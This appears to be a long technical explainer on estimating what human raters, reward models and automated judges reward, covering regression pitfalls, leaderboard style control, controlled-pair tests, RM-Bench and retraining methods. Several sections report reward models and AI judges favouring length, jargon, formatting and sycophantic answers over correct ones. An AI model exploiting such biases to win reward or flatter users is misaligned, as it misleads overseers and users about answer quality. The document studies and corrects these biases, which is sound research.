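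$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ chosen})}{P(B \text{ chosen})} = \sum_k \beta_k\,(x_{A,k} - x_{B,k})$$

Each coefficient $\beta_k$ is the number of Bradley–Terry points associated with one more unit of feature $k$ when the other features in the regression are equal. The analyst then checks how well the fitted model predicts choices held out of the fitting, preferably choices by other raters.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* follows this procedure closely. Participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal details about them and one without. A language model read small batches of these judgements and proposed features that might explain them. In one run, merging duplicates left 12 features. On 291 pairs with a clear preference, the regression correctly predicted 72.8% of choices by participants whose data was not used to fit it. Always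 picking the answer without personal details would have been right 55% of the time. The researchers also excluded those participants' data when generating the features, because features tailored to the test choices would have inflated the accuracy.

When participants judged a pair a second time, they repeated a clear preference 73.9% of the time. If their errors are independent, they pick the response they prefer about 85% of the time, so even a perfect model could predict only about 85% of their choices.

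The largest coefficient was for headings, at 0.646 per standard deviation. If two answers are otherwise evenly matched, adding one standard deviation more headings to one of them raises its chance of winning from 50% to 66%. Length came next, at 0.571. The relevance of the personal details to the question had a coefficient of 0.386. The language model scored relevance without seeing either answer, so both answers share the same score, and it can't favour one of them by itself. The coefficient instead measures an interaction, in which personal details helped more when they were relevant.

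The results also depend on who labels the features. In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) had three language models label 12 qualities of answers to 1,367 maths and logic questions, and labelled a sample themselves. They predicted people's choices with a model built from decision trees, which allows for interactions and nonlinear effects. Plausibility was the most influential quality with GPT-4o's labels, correctness with Gemini's, and completeness with the researchers' own. On a smaller dataset of 80 questions, conciseness counted against an answer with GPT-4o's labels and in its favour with Gemini's.

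### How omitted and correlated features distort a coefficient

Imagine a dataset in which every pair contains one warm response and one plain one. Warmth truly adds 0.2 points and a list adds 1 point, but the AI models that write warmly also tend to write lists:

| Which response has a list | Share of pairs | Warm response's lead | Warm response wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the warm one | 60% | 1.2 | 76.9% |
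| Both or neither | 30% | 0.2 | 55.0% |
| Only the plain one | 10% | −0.8 | 31.0% |
| All pairs | 100% | | 65.7% |

An analyst who records only warmth will estimate its value as ln(0.657/0.343), or about 0.65 points, more than three times the true figure. If she also records lists, the regression separates the two and gives 0.2 for warmth and 1 for lists.

She would not discover her mistake by testing her predictions on held-out pairs. The rule "the warm response wins" would be right in 65.7% of new pairs from the same source, because warmth and lists occur together there too. The rule would fail only if they stopped occurring together, for instance if a developer made responses warmer without adding lists.

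If the warm response always had the list, no number of judgements could separate the value of warmth from the value of the list. If the differences in the two features between responses had a correlation of 0.9, separating their values would take about five times as many judgements as it would if the differences were uncorrelated.

Adding every available feature to the regression isn't a safe remedy. Thorough answers are usually long, so if an analyst holds length equal when estimating the value of thoroughness, she removes part of what she is trying to measure. A badly measured feature causes the opposite problem, because the regression only partly adjusts for that feature. If correct answers tend to be longer and her measure of correctness is crude, the regression will attribute some of the effect of correctness to length.

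A single coefficient also hides interactions, just as an average effect does.

### What PRISM participants rewarded

Chen and colleagues applied this kind of regression to 29,347 PRISM responses from 21 models. Because participants scored each response from 1 to 100, the regression predicts scores instead of choices. Each conversation has its own baseline, so the regression still compares answers that one person received to the same prompt.

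The regression also includes terms for which model wrote each response and where the response appeared on the screen. Without the model term, the estimated value of a feature that is common in a popular model's answers would include the effect of everything else that model does well. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) found that reward models trained on PRISM were highly sensitive to which model had written a response.

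Chen and colleagues computed 12 features from the text. Seven were text proxies, which are simple measures meant to match the attributes that participants had rated for importance beforehand. For factuality, the proxy was the number of figures and capitalised words per 100 words. The other five features, which included length, covered properties that the survey hadn't asked about. These are some of the results:

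| Feature | Surveyed attribute it stands for | Change in score per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Length | None | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | Helpfulness | +3.69 |
| Refusal or disclaimer language | None | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | None | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Fluency | +1.58 |
| Cautionary phrases | Safety | +0.05 |

Model and position alone explained 19.5% of the variation in scores within conversations. Adding the seven text proxies raised this to 22.6%, adding the five other features instead raised it to 23.1%, and adding both sets raised it to 25.6%. The five other features therefore explained at least as much of the variation as the proxies, but most of it remained unexplained.

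In later turns of a conversation, participants compared two answers from the same model, which removes differences between models. Longer answers still scored higher, but the coefficient was only 1.84. The weights from the first turn predicted the preferred answer in 54.8% of these pairs, not far above chance.

The weights also varied with the request. In conversations about controversial topics, the coefficient for length was 1.68 points higher and the penalty for refusal language was 1.18 points smaller. Length also had more weight when the prompt was long. These are interactions between features and context, but controversial conversations differ from others in more than their topic, so the topic alone may not explain the differences in weights.

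The estimated effect of length may partly reflect the value people place on information, so it doesn't show that they value length for its own sake. Participants perceived longer answers as more factual and informative. The regression controlled for the density of figures and names, but this proxy for factuality had almost no connection with how factual an answer seemed to participants, and the regression didn't control for the amount of useful information.

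### Asking raters why they chose

Weak proxies may also help explain why participants' stated priorities matched the models they favoured but not the text measures. The average change in an attribute's weight for each standard deviation of stated priority was 0.00 points with text proxies, and 0.85 points when Chen and colleagues used other participants' perceptions of the model instead.

A possible explanation is that people with strong priorities simply favour models that are good at everything. To check this, Chen and colleagues paired each priority with perceptions of the wrong attribute. In this analysis, the average change was +0.93 for the correct pairings and −0.06 for the wrong ones. Stated priorities therefore seem to track specific attributes as people perceive them. But the perceptions describe a model's chosen answers in general, so the result is better evidence about which models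 people favour than about what they reward in a particular response.

After each conversation, participants also rated how much each attribute had influenced their choice of the best response. These ratings were higher when participants thought the response had done better on the same attribute, with a standardised coefficient of 0.55. The coefficient for the difference in length was at most 0.045. Participants gave both judgements at the same time, so some of the agreement may come from hindsight or a wish to be consistent.

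A rater who says she chose an answer because it was informative may be describing her impression accurately without knowing whether it came from the facts or just the length of the answer. Asking raters for their reasons is therefore a good way to learn what they thought of a response, but it doesn't reliably show which features of the text to change.

Concrete requests were more useful. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight, even when they had asked in earlier conversations. The program that searched for these requests missed most of them, so the strength of the connection is uncertain. Still, "Would you have preferred a shorter answer?" is probably a better question about length than "Why did you choose this one?"

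None of this personal information helped much in predicting choices. A model with the same weights for everybody put 65.8% of held-out pairs in the right order, averaged over participants. The best personal information, such as a participant's written feedback on other conversations, added only 0.13 percentage points. Using a more flexible model, still the same for everybody, added 1.11 points.

People may want different things even though this gain is small. Chen and colleagues estimate that the weight on length averages 0.23 across participants, with a standard deviation of 0.17, on a scale that adjusts for how widely each person spreads their scores. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of participants prefer shorter answers. The median participant had six conversations, which was too little data to reliably identify who those participants are.

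### Discovering features instead of listing them

A regression can only include features that somebody has thought to measure. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find features in the data. They convert each response into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that reconstructs this difference from 32 numbers, only about four of which are nonzero for a typical pair. This restriction makes each number more likely to represent one recognisable difference between the responses, such as the use of emojis.

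A language model reads five pairs in which one of these numbers is large and describes what distinguishes the responses. The last step regresses human choices on each feature, controlling for the difference in length.

A description written from five examples may be wrong, so Movva and colleagues tested it on 300 other pairs in which the feature was active. A second language model judged which response fit the description better, and they kept the feature only if that model's verdicts correlated significantly with the autoencoder's numbers. They also compared the features with explanations that some raters had written for their choices. In a sample of 5,000 pairs, at least one of the four active features matched the rater's explanation 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features chosen at random. The 33.3% rate shows that the matching was lenient, but the gap is still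 large. Three outside researchers judged all 47 features that predicted choices to be interpretable, and 41 to be helpful.

Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) adapted the method to automated judges in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*. They collected choices from three language models on 27,734 pairs and compared five ways of finding 32 features. They also tested each description by asking a language model which response fit it better, for 100 pairs that the describing model hadn't seen, and checked whether the verdicts matched the feature's direction more closely than shuffled verdicts would. The feature was strong in these pairs, so the test was easier than one that includes weaker cases.

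The autoencoder produced 18 descriptions that passed, compared with 4 from principal component analysis. Two other methods, which learned features by training a network to predict the judge's choices, predicted those choices much better, with a ROC-AUC of 0.81 to 0.84 compared with 0.61 to 0.67, but no more than six of their descriptions passed. Wedgwood and colleagues take the difference in prediction as a sign of strong nonlinearity. The better predictors also had access to the prompt, so some of their advantage may come from features whose effect depends on the question. A list of readable features with fixed weights therefore leaves out much of what decides a judge's choice.

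*Inverse Constitutional AI*, an earlier method, extracts written principles from preference data and tests whether a language model can use them to reconstruct the original choices. The tests include artificial data generated from known principles. Such data is the only direct way to check whether a method recovers the reasons behind choices, though artificial raters are simpler than people.

Movva and colleagues acknowledge that, with real data, a feature may be well described and still have had no influence on raters' choices. In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasising sustainability was associated with a 34-percentage-point drop in a response's predicted win rate. Yet 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that the raters probably weren't hostile to sustainability, but that it was irrelevant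 to those prompts. If so, the drop is no guide to how they would judge an answer to a question about the environment.

Some preferences reverse between datasets. LMArena users favoured an informal tone, while PRISM participants disliked it. The raters, prompts and responses all differ between the two datasets, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these differences explains the reversal. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. Their results therefore can't show how raters weigh tone against accuracy.

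### Style control on a leaderboard

Leaderboards have a related problem, because a model can win by writing longer or better-formatted answers without being more accurate. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced an adjustment called style control for Chatbot Arena, the platform later renamed LMArena and now called Arena. It adds differences in style to the Bradley–Terry model that ranks the competitors:

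$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = \theta_A - \theta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k$$

Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, and $\gamma_k$ is the weight on style feature $k$. The difference $z_k$ is the gap between the two responses divided by their total, and then put on a common scale. Before that last step, answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The original version covered length and three kinds of formatting:

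| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | | | |

Omitting one feature from a regression can greatly change the estimated value of another. The coefficient for lists falls by 72% when length is added, because answers with lists tend to be longer. The coefficient for length hardly changes when formatting is added.

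Controlling for both length and formatting lowered GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. In LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) extended the method to the number of emojis and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. They also announced plans to apply it to every category of the leaderboard.

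The formula has no interaction terms, so it gives extra length the same value for every kind of question, model, and formatting. The PRISM results give reason to doubt this, since length mattered more for some requests than for others.

Suppose extra length adds 0.4 points on questions that need detail and subtracts 0.2 on simple ones. The regression, fitted to equal numbers of both, gives length a weight of about 0.1. A model that writes long answers only to questions that need detail gains 0.4 points on them, and the regression attributes 0.1 of this to style and 0.3 to the model's strength. A model that pads its answers to simple questions loses 0.2 points on them, and the regression adds 0.1 for length and subtracts 0.3 from the model's strength. This may be a reasonable way to rank models, since judging how much detail to give is a skill, but the adjusted strengths still contain some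 of the effect of style.

The adjustment can also remove real differences in quality. LMSYS gives the example of a step-by-step explanation in an answer to a reasoning question, which may make the answer both longer and better. Holding length equal can attribute the value of that explanation to length instead of to the model that wrote it. For this reason, LMSYS described the analysis as observational and planned randomised trials.

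### When a controlled test is needed

Regression estimates are most reliable for predicting choices between responses like those in the data. A developer who wants to know which answers LMArena users will pick next month doesn't need to know why they pick them, as long as the users, prompts and models stay much the same.

Before claiming that raters value a feature, an analyst should check whether its coefficient holds when other features are added and when both answers come from the same model. On Chatbot Arena, the coefficient for length holds when other features are added, but the one for lists is much less stable. On PRISM, the length coefficient keeps its direction when both answers come from the same model. Even a stable coefficient can be misleading if nobody has measured something important, such as how much useful information an answer contains. Reber and colleagues' comparison of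 naive and double-rewrite estimates for reward models is a reason for caution, since the naive ones greatly overstated the effect of length.

A developer who plans to change a feature needs a controlled test to find out what the change will do, because the features that used to accompany it may not change with it. A controlled test is also necessary when two features almost always occur together, or when the data contain few examples of the relevant context.

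Existing data can still help an analyst decide what to test. For example, she could follow up the sustainability result by writing controlled pairs for two sets of questions, one from users who care about the environment and one where the environment is irrelevant. If raters reject the greener answer only in the second set, irrelevance explains the original coefficient better than a dislike of sustainability does.

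## Testing reward models and automated judges with controlled pairs

Developers use reward models and automated judges in place of human raters, so they need to know whether these models respond to a feature as people do. Controlled pairs offer a direct test, because people and models can judge the same two responses. The procedure has four steps:

1. Build controlled pairs for one feature, over the prompts that matter, and check them for off-target changes.
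2. Give the pairs to the model. A reward model scores each response separately, and the higher score wins. An automated judge should see each pair in both orders, to balance out any effect of position.
3. Collect human judgements on the same pairs.
4. Compare how often people and the model choose the version with more of the feature, and how often they disagree about the same pair.

A reward model's choices are hard to interpret without the third step, which compares them with human preferences. Suppose the model gives the warm version the higher score in 80 of 100 pairs. If people also choose the warm version in 80, the model's preference for warmth matches theirs. If they choose it in 50, the model overvalues warmth, and if they choose it in 95, the model undervalues it. Human preferences are unnecessary only when something else determines which response is better, such as a factual error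 in one of them.

### Five features, seven models

Bharadwaj and colleagues followed this procedure for five features: length, structure (such as numbered lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many broad claims with little detail). For length, structure and jargon, they used the same 100 single-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used 100 questions about research on language processing. They made the pairs with the double-rewrite method, so both versions of each answer were rewrites.

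Three people judged each pair and could call a tie. The researchers then tested four reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and three automated judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

They summarised the results with two measures. Let $y_i'$ be the version of response $i$ with more of the feature, $y_i$ the version with less, and $R$ the reward model's score. The function $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Skew is the share of the $N$ pairs in which the model favours the version with more of the feature:

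$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[R(y_i') > R(y_i)\big]$$

Let $h_i$ be 1 if most raters prefer $y_i'$ and 0 otherwise. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model and the human majority disagree:

$$\text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big|\,\mathbb{1}\big[R(y_i') > R(y_i)\big] - h_i\Big|$$

With an automated judge, the verdict replaces the comparison of scores. A model's skew can match the human rate even when its miscalibration is high. For example, if people choose the warm version in 50 of 100 pairs and the model chooses it only in the other 50, both choose it half the time, but the model's miscalibration is 100% because it disagrees with people on every pair.

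Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. They chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The reward models chose the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, but people chose it about as often. Structure was the feature on which the reward models matched people most closely, although it would have looked like the worst of the five biases in a test without human judgements.

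The automated judges chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models' skew for sycophancy was close to the human rate, but their miscalibration was 40.6%.

### How much of the disagreement is noise

Miscalibration counts a disagreement as the model's error even when the human majority is wrong about what people prefer. Suppose each rater picks the response that people truly prefer 70% of the time. The majority of three raters is then right in 78% of pairs, so a perfect model would still show a miscalibration of about 22%. With nine raters per pair, this would drop to about 10%. A model that guessed at random would score 50%, so with three such raters, 39.4% is more than halfway from a perfect model's score to a random one's.

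The floor is probably higher for some features. Bharadwaj and colleagues report a measure of agreement that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds:

| Feature | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | 85.7% |
| Structure | 80.7% |
| Jargon | 77.3% |
| Sycophancy | 74.1% |
| Length | 71.9% |

If three raters chose by tossing coins, all three would agree a quarter of the time, and on average ¼ × 1 + ¾ × ⅔, or 75%, of raters would side with the majority. Raters agreed about sycophancy and length no more than that. The average across pairs can still be informative, since the majority chose the shorter version in about two thirds of them. But the majority vote on a single pair is weak evidence about that pair, so a model's disagreement with it shows little.

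The finding about automated judges and sycophancy is more reliable because it depends on the average. With 100 pairs, chance alone could move a human rate of 50% by about 10 percentage points, much less than the gap between 50% and the judges' 75–85%. The low agreement suggests that many raters may have had no settled preference between a neutral answer and a mildly agreeable one, while the judges consistently favoured the agreeable one.

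### From training data to retraining

All four reward models were trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its pairs. When only one response in a pair was structured, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time.

The figures for jargon show why such data can mislead a reward model. People leaned slightly towards jargon in the training data but rejected it in about four out of five controlled pairs. One likely reason is that experts use more technical terms and give more accurate answers, so jargon accompanied the better answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest another reason, that raters notice a feature more when it is isolated. On the controlled pairs, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a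 reward model.

The researchers then tried to correct the reward models with new training pairs. They took Skywork pairs in which neither response had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and trained the models to keep preferring the chosen response. They needed only 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and the human rate fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed.

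The averages conceal large differences between features:

| Feature | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

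Miscalibration clearly fell only for vagueness and jargon, and it may have risen for structure and sycophancy. This is due to the training pairs, in which the feature always appeared in the losing response, so training could only lower its value. That helps when a model overvalues the feature, but these models already favoured structure about as often as people did, and sycophancy slightly less often. A developer should therefore compare the model's preferences with people's before retraining it, and leave alone the features on which they already agree.

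### What the pairs leave out

The choice of prompts limits what these results show about each feature. Broad, unspecific answers are a clear fault when the question is about a research literature, but a beginner who asks what statistics is might want one. The vagueness and sycophancy pairs also came from different kinds of prompt, so the results can't establish that models misjudge vagueness more than sycophancy in general. Three of the paper's authors judged the vagueness pairs because the questions required expertise. They knew the hypothesis, which may have raised both their agreement and the models' measured error.

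The paper's appendix prints the same instruction to GPT-4o for removing structure as for removing sycophancy, which is to remove agreeable language. This is probably a copying mistake, but if the researchers did use that instruction, the structured and unstructured versions may have differed less in structure than intended.

Bharadwaj and colleagues varied one feature at a time, so their pairs can't show whether a reward model scores lists higher in long answers than in short ones, or whether it penalizes an error less when the answer flatters the user. A model could match people on every one-feature test and still combine the features differently. For example, it might give structure the same weight as people do when both answers are correct, but score a structured answer with a factual error above a correct, unstructured answer that people would prefer.

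### Crossing style with correctness

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a test in which style competes with correctness. It has a correct and an incorrect response to each of 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, mathematics, code and safety. For general knowledge, GPT-4o inserted factual errors into its own answers, and people checked the results. For mathematics and code, the researchers sampled several answers from GPT-4o and kept a correct one and an incorrect one. For safety, the "correct" response is a refusal if the request is harmful and an answer if it only sounds harmful.

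GPT-4o then produced each response in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting, such as headings and lists. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt, in three groups:

- In the three *Easy* comparisons, the correct response has the richer style.
- In the three *Normal* comparisons, both responses have the same style.
- In the three *Hard* comparisons, the incorrect response has the richer style.

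A reward model passes a comparison if it scores the correct response higher. The standard is correctness, so the test doesn't need human preferences as a baseline. A model that fails may still match the raters' preferences accurately, if style swayed the raters too.

Suppose correctness adds $c$ points to a response's score and a richer style adds $s$. The correct response then leads by $c + s$ in an Easy comparison, by $c$ in a Normal one and by $c - s$ in a Hard one. If $c$ is 0.5 and $s$ is 1, the model gets the Easy and Normal comparisons right and the Hard one wrong.

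One of the paper's examples comes close to this. A short, correct explanation of Schrödinger's cat scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made it wrong but lowered the score by only 0.01. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised its score to 4.66, higher than the correct answer's. The example doesn't include a correct answer with the same clause added, so we can't tell whether the clause would have added the same 0.19 points to it.

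The full benchmark does contain all the versions needed to measure that interaction. The effect of a rich style in correct answers, minus its effect in wrong ones, is

$$\big[R(\text{correct, rich}) - R(\text{correct, plain})\big] - \big[R(\text{wrong, rich}) - R(\text{wrong, plain})\big]$$

$$= \big[R(\text{correct, rich}) - R(\text{wrong, rich})\big] - \big[R(\text{correct, plain}) - R(\text{wrong, plain})\big]$$

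The second line contains only comparisons between responses in the same style, so an analyst can measure the interaction by checking whether the correct answer's lead is larger in one style than in another. The standard Normal score doesn't show this difference because it averages across styles and counts how often the correct answer wins, not by how much.

The styles don't perfectly separate style from content either. The concise versions are summaries, so they leave out information as well as words. In the general-knowledge set, the detailed wrong answers averaged 406 tokens and the detailed correct ones 351, so a preference for longer answers would favour the wrong answer even in some Normal comparisons.

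### How scores on RM-Bench have changed

In 2024 the best reward model on this test was right in 70.1% of comparisons overall but only 46.6% of the Hard ones, where guessing would give 50%. On Hard comparisons in mathematics and code, it chose the wrong answer about 70% of the time. Those figures are now history:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (best in 2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
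| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (also tested in 2024) | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |
| BR-RM-Qwen-8B | 91.7% | 87.3% | 76.1% | 85.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | | | | 92.8% |

The third row comes from *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) and the last from *Skill-RM* (2026), which also introduces a system that scores 91.5%. A model that averages 92.8% must score at least 78.4% on the Hard comparisons, even if it scores perfectly on the others. The first and last models in the table use the same underlying language model, so the gain isn't due to a larger language model. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the newer model learned from 26 million curated preference pairs.

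A high Hard score alone doesn't prove that a model ignores style. SOLAR-10.7B scored higher on Hard comparisons than on Easy ones, which suggests that it favoured plain answers. The gap between the Easy and Hard scores is a better guide to how much style matters, and the Normal score is a better guide to how well the model recognises correctness. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, retrained a reward model after reweighting its training pairs. Its Hard score rose by 14.2 percentage points, its Easy score fell by 14.0, and its Normal score fell by 1.5. The retrained model relied less on style but was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

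BR-RM-Qwen-8B still has a gap of 15.6 points between Easy and Hard, so style continues to affect its choices. Newer models may also have improved partly because their developers could test against RM-Bench, which has been public since 2024. Reward models look weaker on other tests. *Skywork-Reward-V2*'s 8-billion-parameter model remained highly susceptible to several of the 12 biases in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026). *RMGAP* (2026) uses responses in controlled styles to test whether reward models can follow diverse preferences. Recognising which style a particular person wants is a different skill from resisting style when it conflicts with correctness, and the best of 24 models chose correctly in 69.97% of pairs.

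These tests are more useful if they also predict how well assistants trained with the reward models will perform. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between reward models' scores on RM-Bench and the performance of the language models trained with them. That is encouraging, but it comes from only four reward models and is not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

### Newer tests of automated judges

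Soumik (*Judging the Judges*, 2026) compared Markdown with plain prose that had the same content, and expected an unbiased judge to call a tie. The share of verdicts for Markdown minus the share for prose was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Two people judged 30 of the pairs and chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five automated judges chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. With so few pairs, the human rate could easily be off by 15 points, so a judge at 97% clearly differs from these two people, but a judge at 73% may not.

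Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters, by contrast, chose structured answers about nine times out of ten. A judge that favours formatting 90% of the time would look well calibrated compared with those raters, but badly biased compared with Soumik's annotators. The two studies used different edits, questions and raters, so each human rate may be right for its own setting. An analyst therefore can't use a human baseline from another study, even for a feature with a similar name.

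Soumik also found that the effect of length depends on what the extra words add. When an answer was padded to nearly three times its length, Llama 3.3 favoured the longer version and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter one. When the shorter version was truncated, all five judges chose the complete one at least 88% of the time.

More recent judges appear in Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* They started from pairs in which one answer was better, then changed one of the two and recorded how the verdicts shifted. For the changes below, both answers reached the correct result, but one was clearer. The numbers are changes in the percentage of verdicts for the edited answer:

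| Judge | Emotional tone, better answer | Emotional tone, worse answer | Padding, better answer | Padding, worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −16 | +5 | +9 | +13 |
| GPT-4o | −61 | 0 | −4 | +2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −77 | −4 | −19 | −4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −55 | −1 | −12 | −1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −60 | −1 | −11 | −2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −70 | −2 | −10 | −1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −68 | −1 | −18 | −1 |

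The last five judges are models from 2026. The prompt told every judge to disregard length, but these five penalise padding and GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded it. The order of the answers hardly affects their verdicts. Swapping the answers changed more of them than resending the same prompt did, but by at most 6 percentage points. For GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, the differences were 37 and 21 points.

A test that padded only the worse answer would have missed that the 2026 judges penalize padding. Padding lowered the better answer's win rate much more than the worse answer's, but this may not mean that the effect of padding depends on quality. The judges already chose the better answer in 94% to 98% of the unedited pairs, so the worse answer's win rate could barely fall. Testing pairs of more equal quality would show whether there is a real interaction.

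Counting verdicts also misses effects too small to change the winner. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight models that return a probability for each answer instead of writing text. When an answer had a feature such as an emotional tone or an invented citation, the typical model's probability moved by more than 0.10 without changing the winner in roughly a fifth of cases. Such shifts matter if developers use the probability as a score in training, so a test of a reward model should report differences in score as well as wins.

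The study has no human judgements, so its largest effect is the hardest to interpret. One of the angry rewrites begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?", and many people would probably mark that answer down too. Emotional rewriting may also make an explanation less clear, and clarity was the main difference between the two answers. Some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others almost none, so the effect of tone depends heavily on the pair. The drop of 55 to 77 points is a serious fault if people still prefer the better answer despite its tone, but if they reject the same rewrites as the judges, the judges are responding to tone or clarity much as a reader would.

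## Training models on controlled pairs

When a test shows that a reward model misjudges a feature, a developer can add controlled pairs to its training data, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did for jargon and vagueness. The model will apply what it learns to prompts and responses unlike those in the pairs, so if the feature's effect depends on context, training can correct the model in one context and make it worse in another.

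### What a model learns from one pair

Suppose a reward model scores a response by adding up weights for its features. In an ordinary training pair, the chosen response is correct, warm and set out as a list, while the rejected one is wrong, plain and in prose. One training step changes the weight $w_k$ of feature $k$ by

$$\Delta w_k = \eta\,(1-p)\,(x_{\text{chosen},k} - x_{\text{rejected},k})$$

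Here $x$ is 1 if a response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, $p$ is the probability the model currently gives to the rater's choice, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. If all the weights start at zero, $p$ is 0.5, and the weights for correctness, warmth and lists each rise by $0.5\eta$, even if the rater cared only about correctness.

If the two responses differ only in correctness, the last bracket is zero for warmth and lists, so only the weight for correctness changes. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the ambiguity of ordinary pairs as a credit assignment problem. For example, one public dataset pairs replies that may have little in common except that they answer the same Reddit post. Many such pairs can resolve the ambiguity if the features vary independently, but not if warm answers nearly always contain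 lists.

Real reward models have no labelled weights, but the same ambiguity affects them. They can also learn from off-target changes. If a rewriting model makes every corrected answer longer, the reward model will learn from the new pairs to favour length as well as correctness.

### Crome: pairs that should matter and pairs that shouldn't

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues address this problem in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* with a method called Crome, which works in five steps:

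1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the qualities that ought to decide between answers to a question, such as factual accuracy and relevance. The paper calls these causal attributes, and calls everything else that goes along with preferences, such as length, spurious.
2. The language model rewrites existing answers, changing one causal attribute at a time. It improves weaker answers and degrades better ones, and the training label always favours the better version.
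3. The developers attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label each pair a tie.
4. They discard new pairs that an ordinary reward model already judges correctly and with confidence.
5. They train the reward model on the original pairs and the remaining new ones.

For the exercise answer, step 2 might change "reduces stress" to "increases stress". Step 3 might place the correct and incorrect versions under the question "How do I renew a passport?" Neither version answers that question, so the reward model has to give them the same score, even if one is longer or better formatted. The developers don't need to know in advance which superficial features the reward model might exploit, because the two texts must get equal scores however they differ.

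The training objective combines the usual Bradley–Terry penalty with a second penalty for the ties. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two scores in a pair, and $\sigma$ the logistic function:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{\text{preferences}} \log \sigma(\Delta) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{ties}} \big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

The paper prints the tie term with the opposite sign, which must be a misprint because it would reward score differences between tied answers. With $\lambda$ set to 1, as in the experiments, a tied pair has a loss of 0.69 if the scores are equal, 0.81 if they differ by 1 point and 1.13 if they differ by 2.

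The ties train the model not to reward length when both answers are irrelevant. This carries over to relevant answers only if the model treats length the same way in both cases. A flexible model could give every irrelevant answer the same low score and still reward length in relevant ones, so the method relies on an assumption much like additivity.

Srivastava and colleagues also tried ties between relevant answers, which they made by rewriting the worse answer in a pair to match the better one's content while keeping its own style. Models trained with any kind of tie did better than those trained only on the pairs from step 2. Ties under unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench, the general test of reward models. Ties between relevant answers worked best on reWordBench, which rephrases prompts and answers or adds irrelevant text without changing their meaning. This pattern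 would be expected if what models learn from irrelevant answers carries over only partly to relevant ones, though other differences between the two kinds of rewrite could also explain it.

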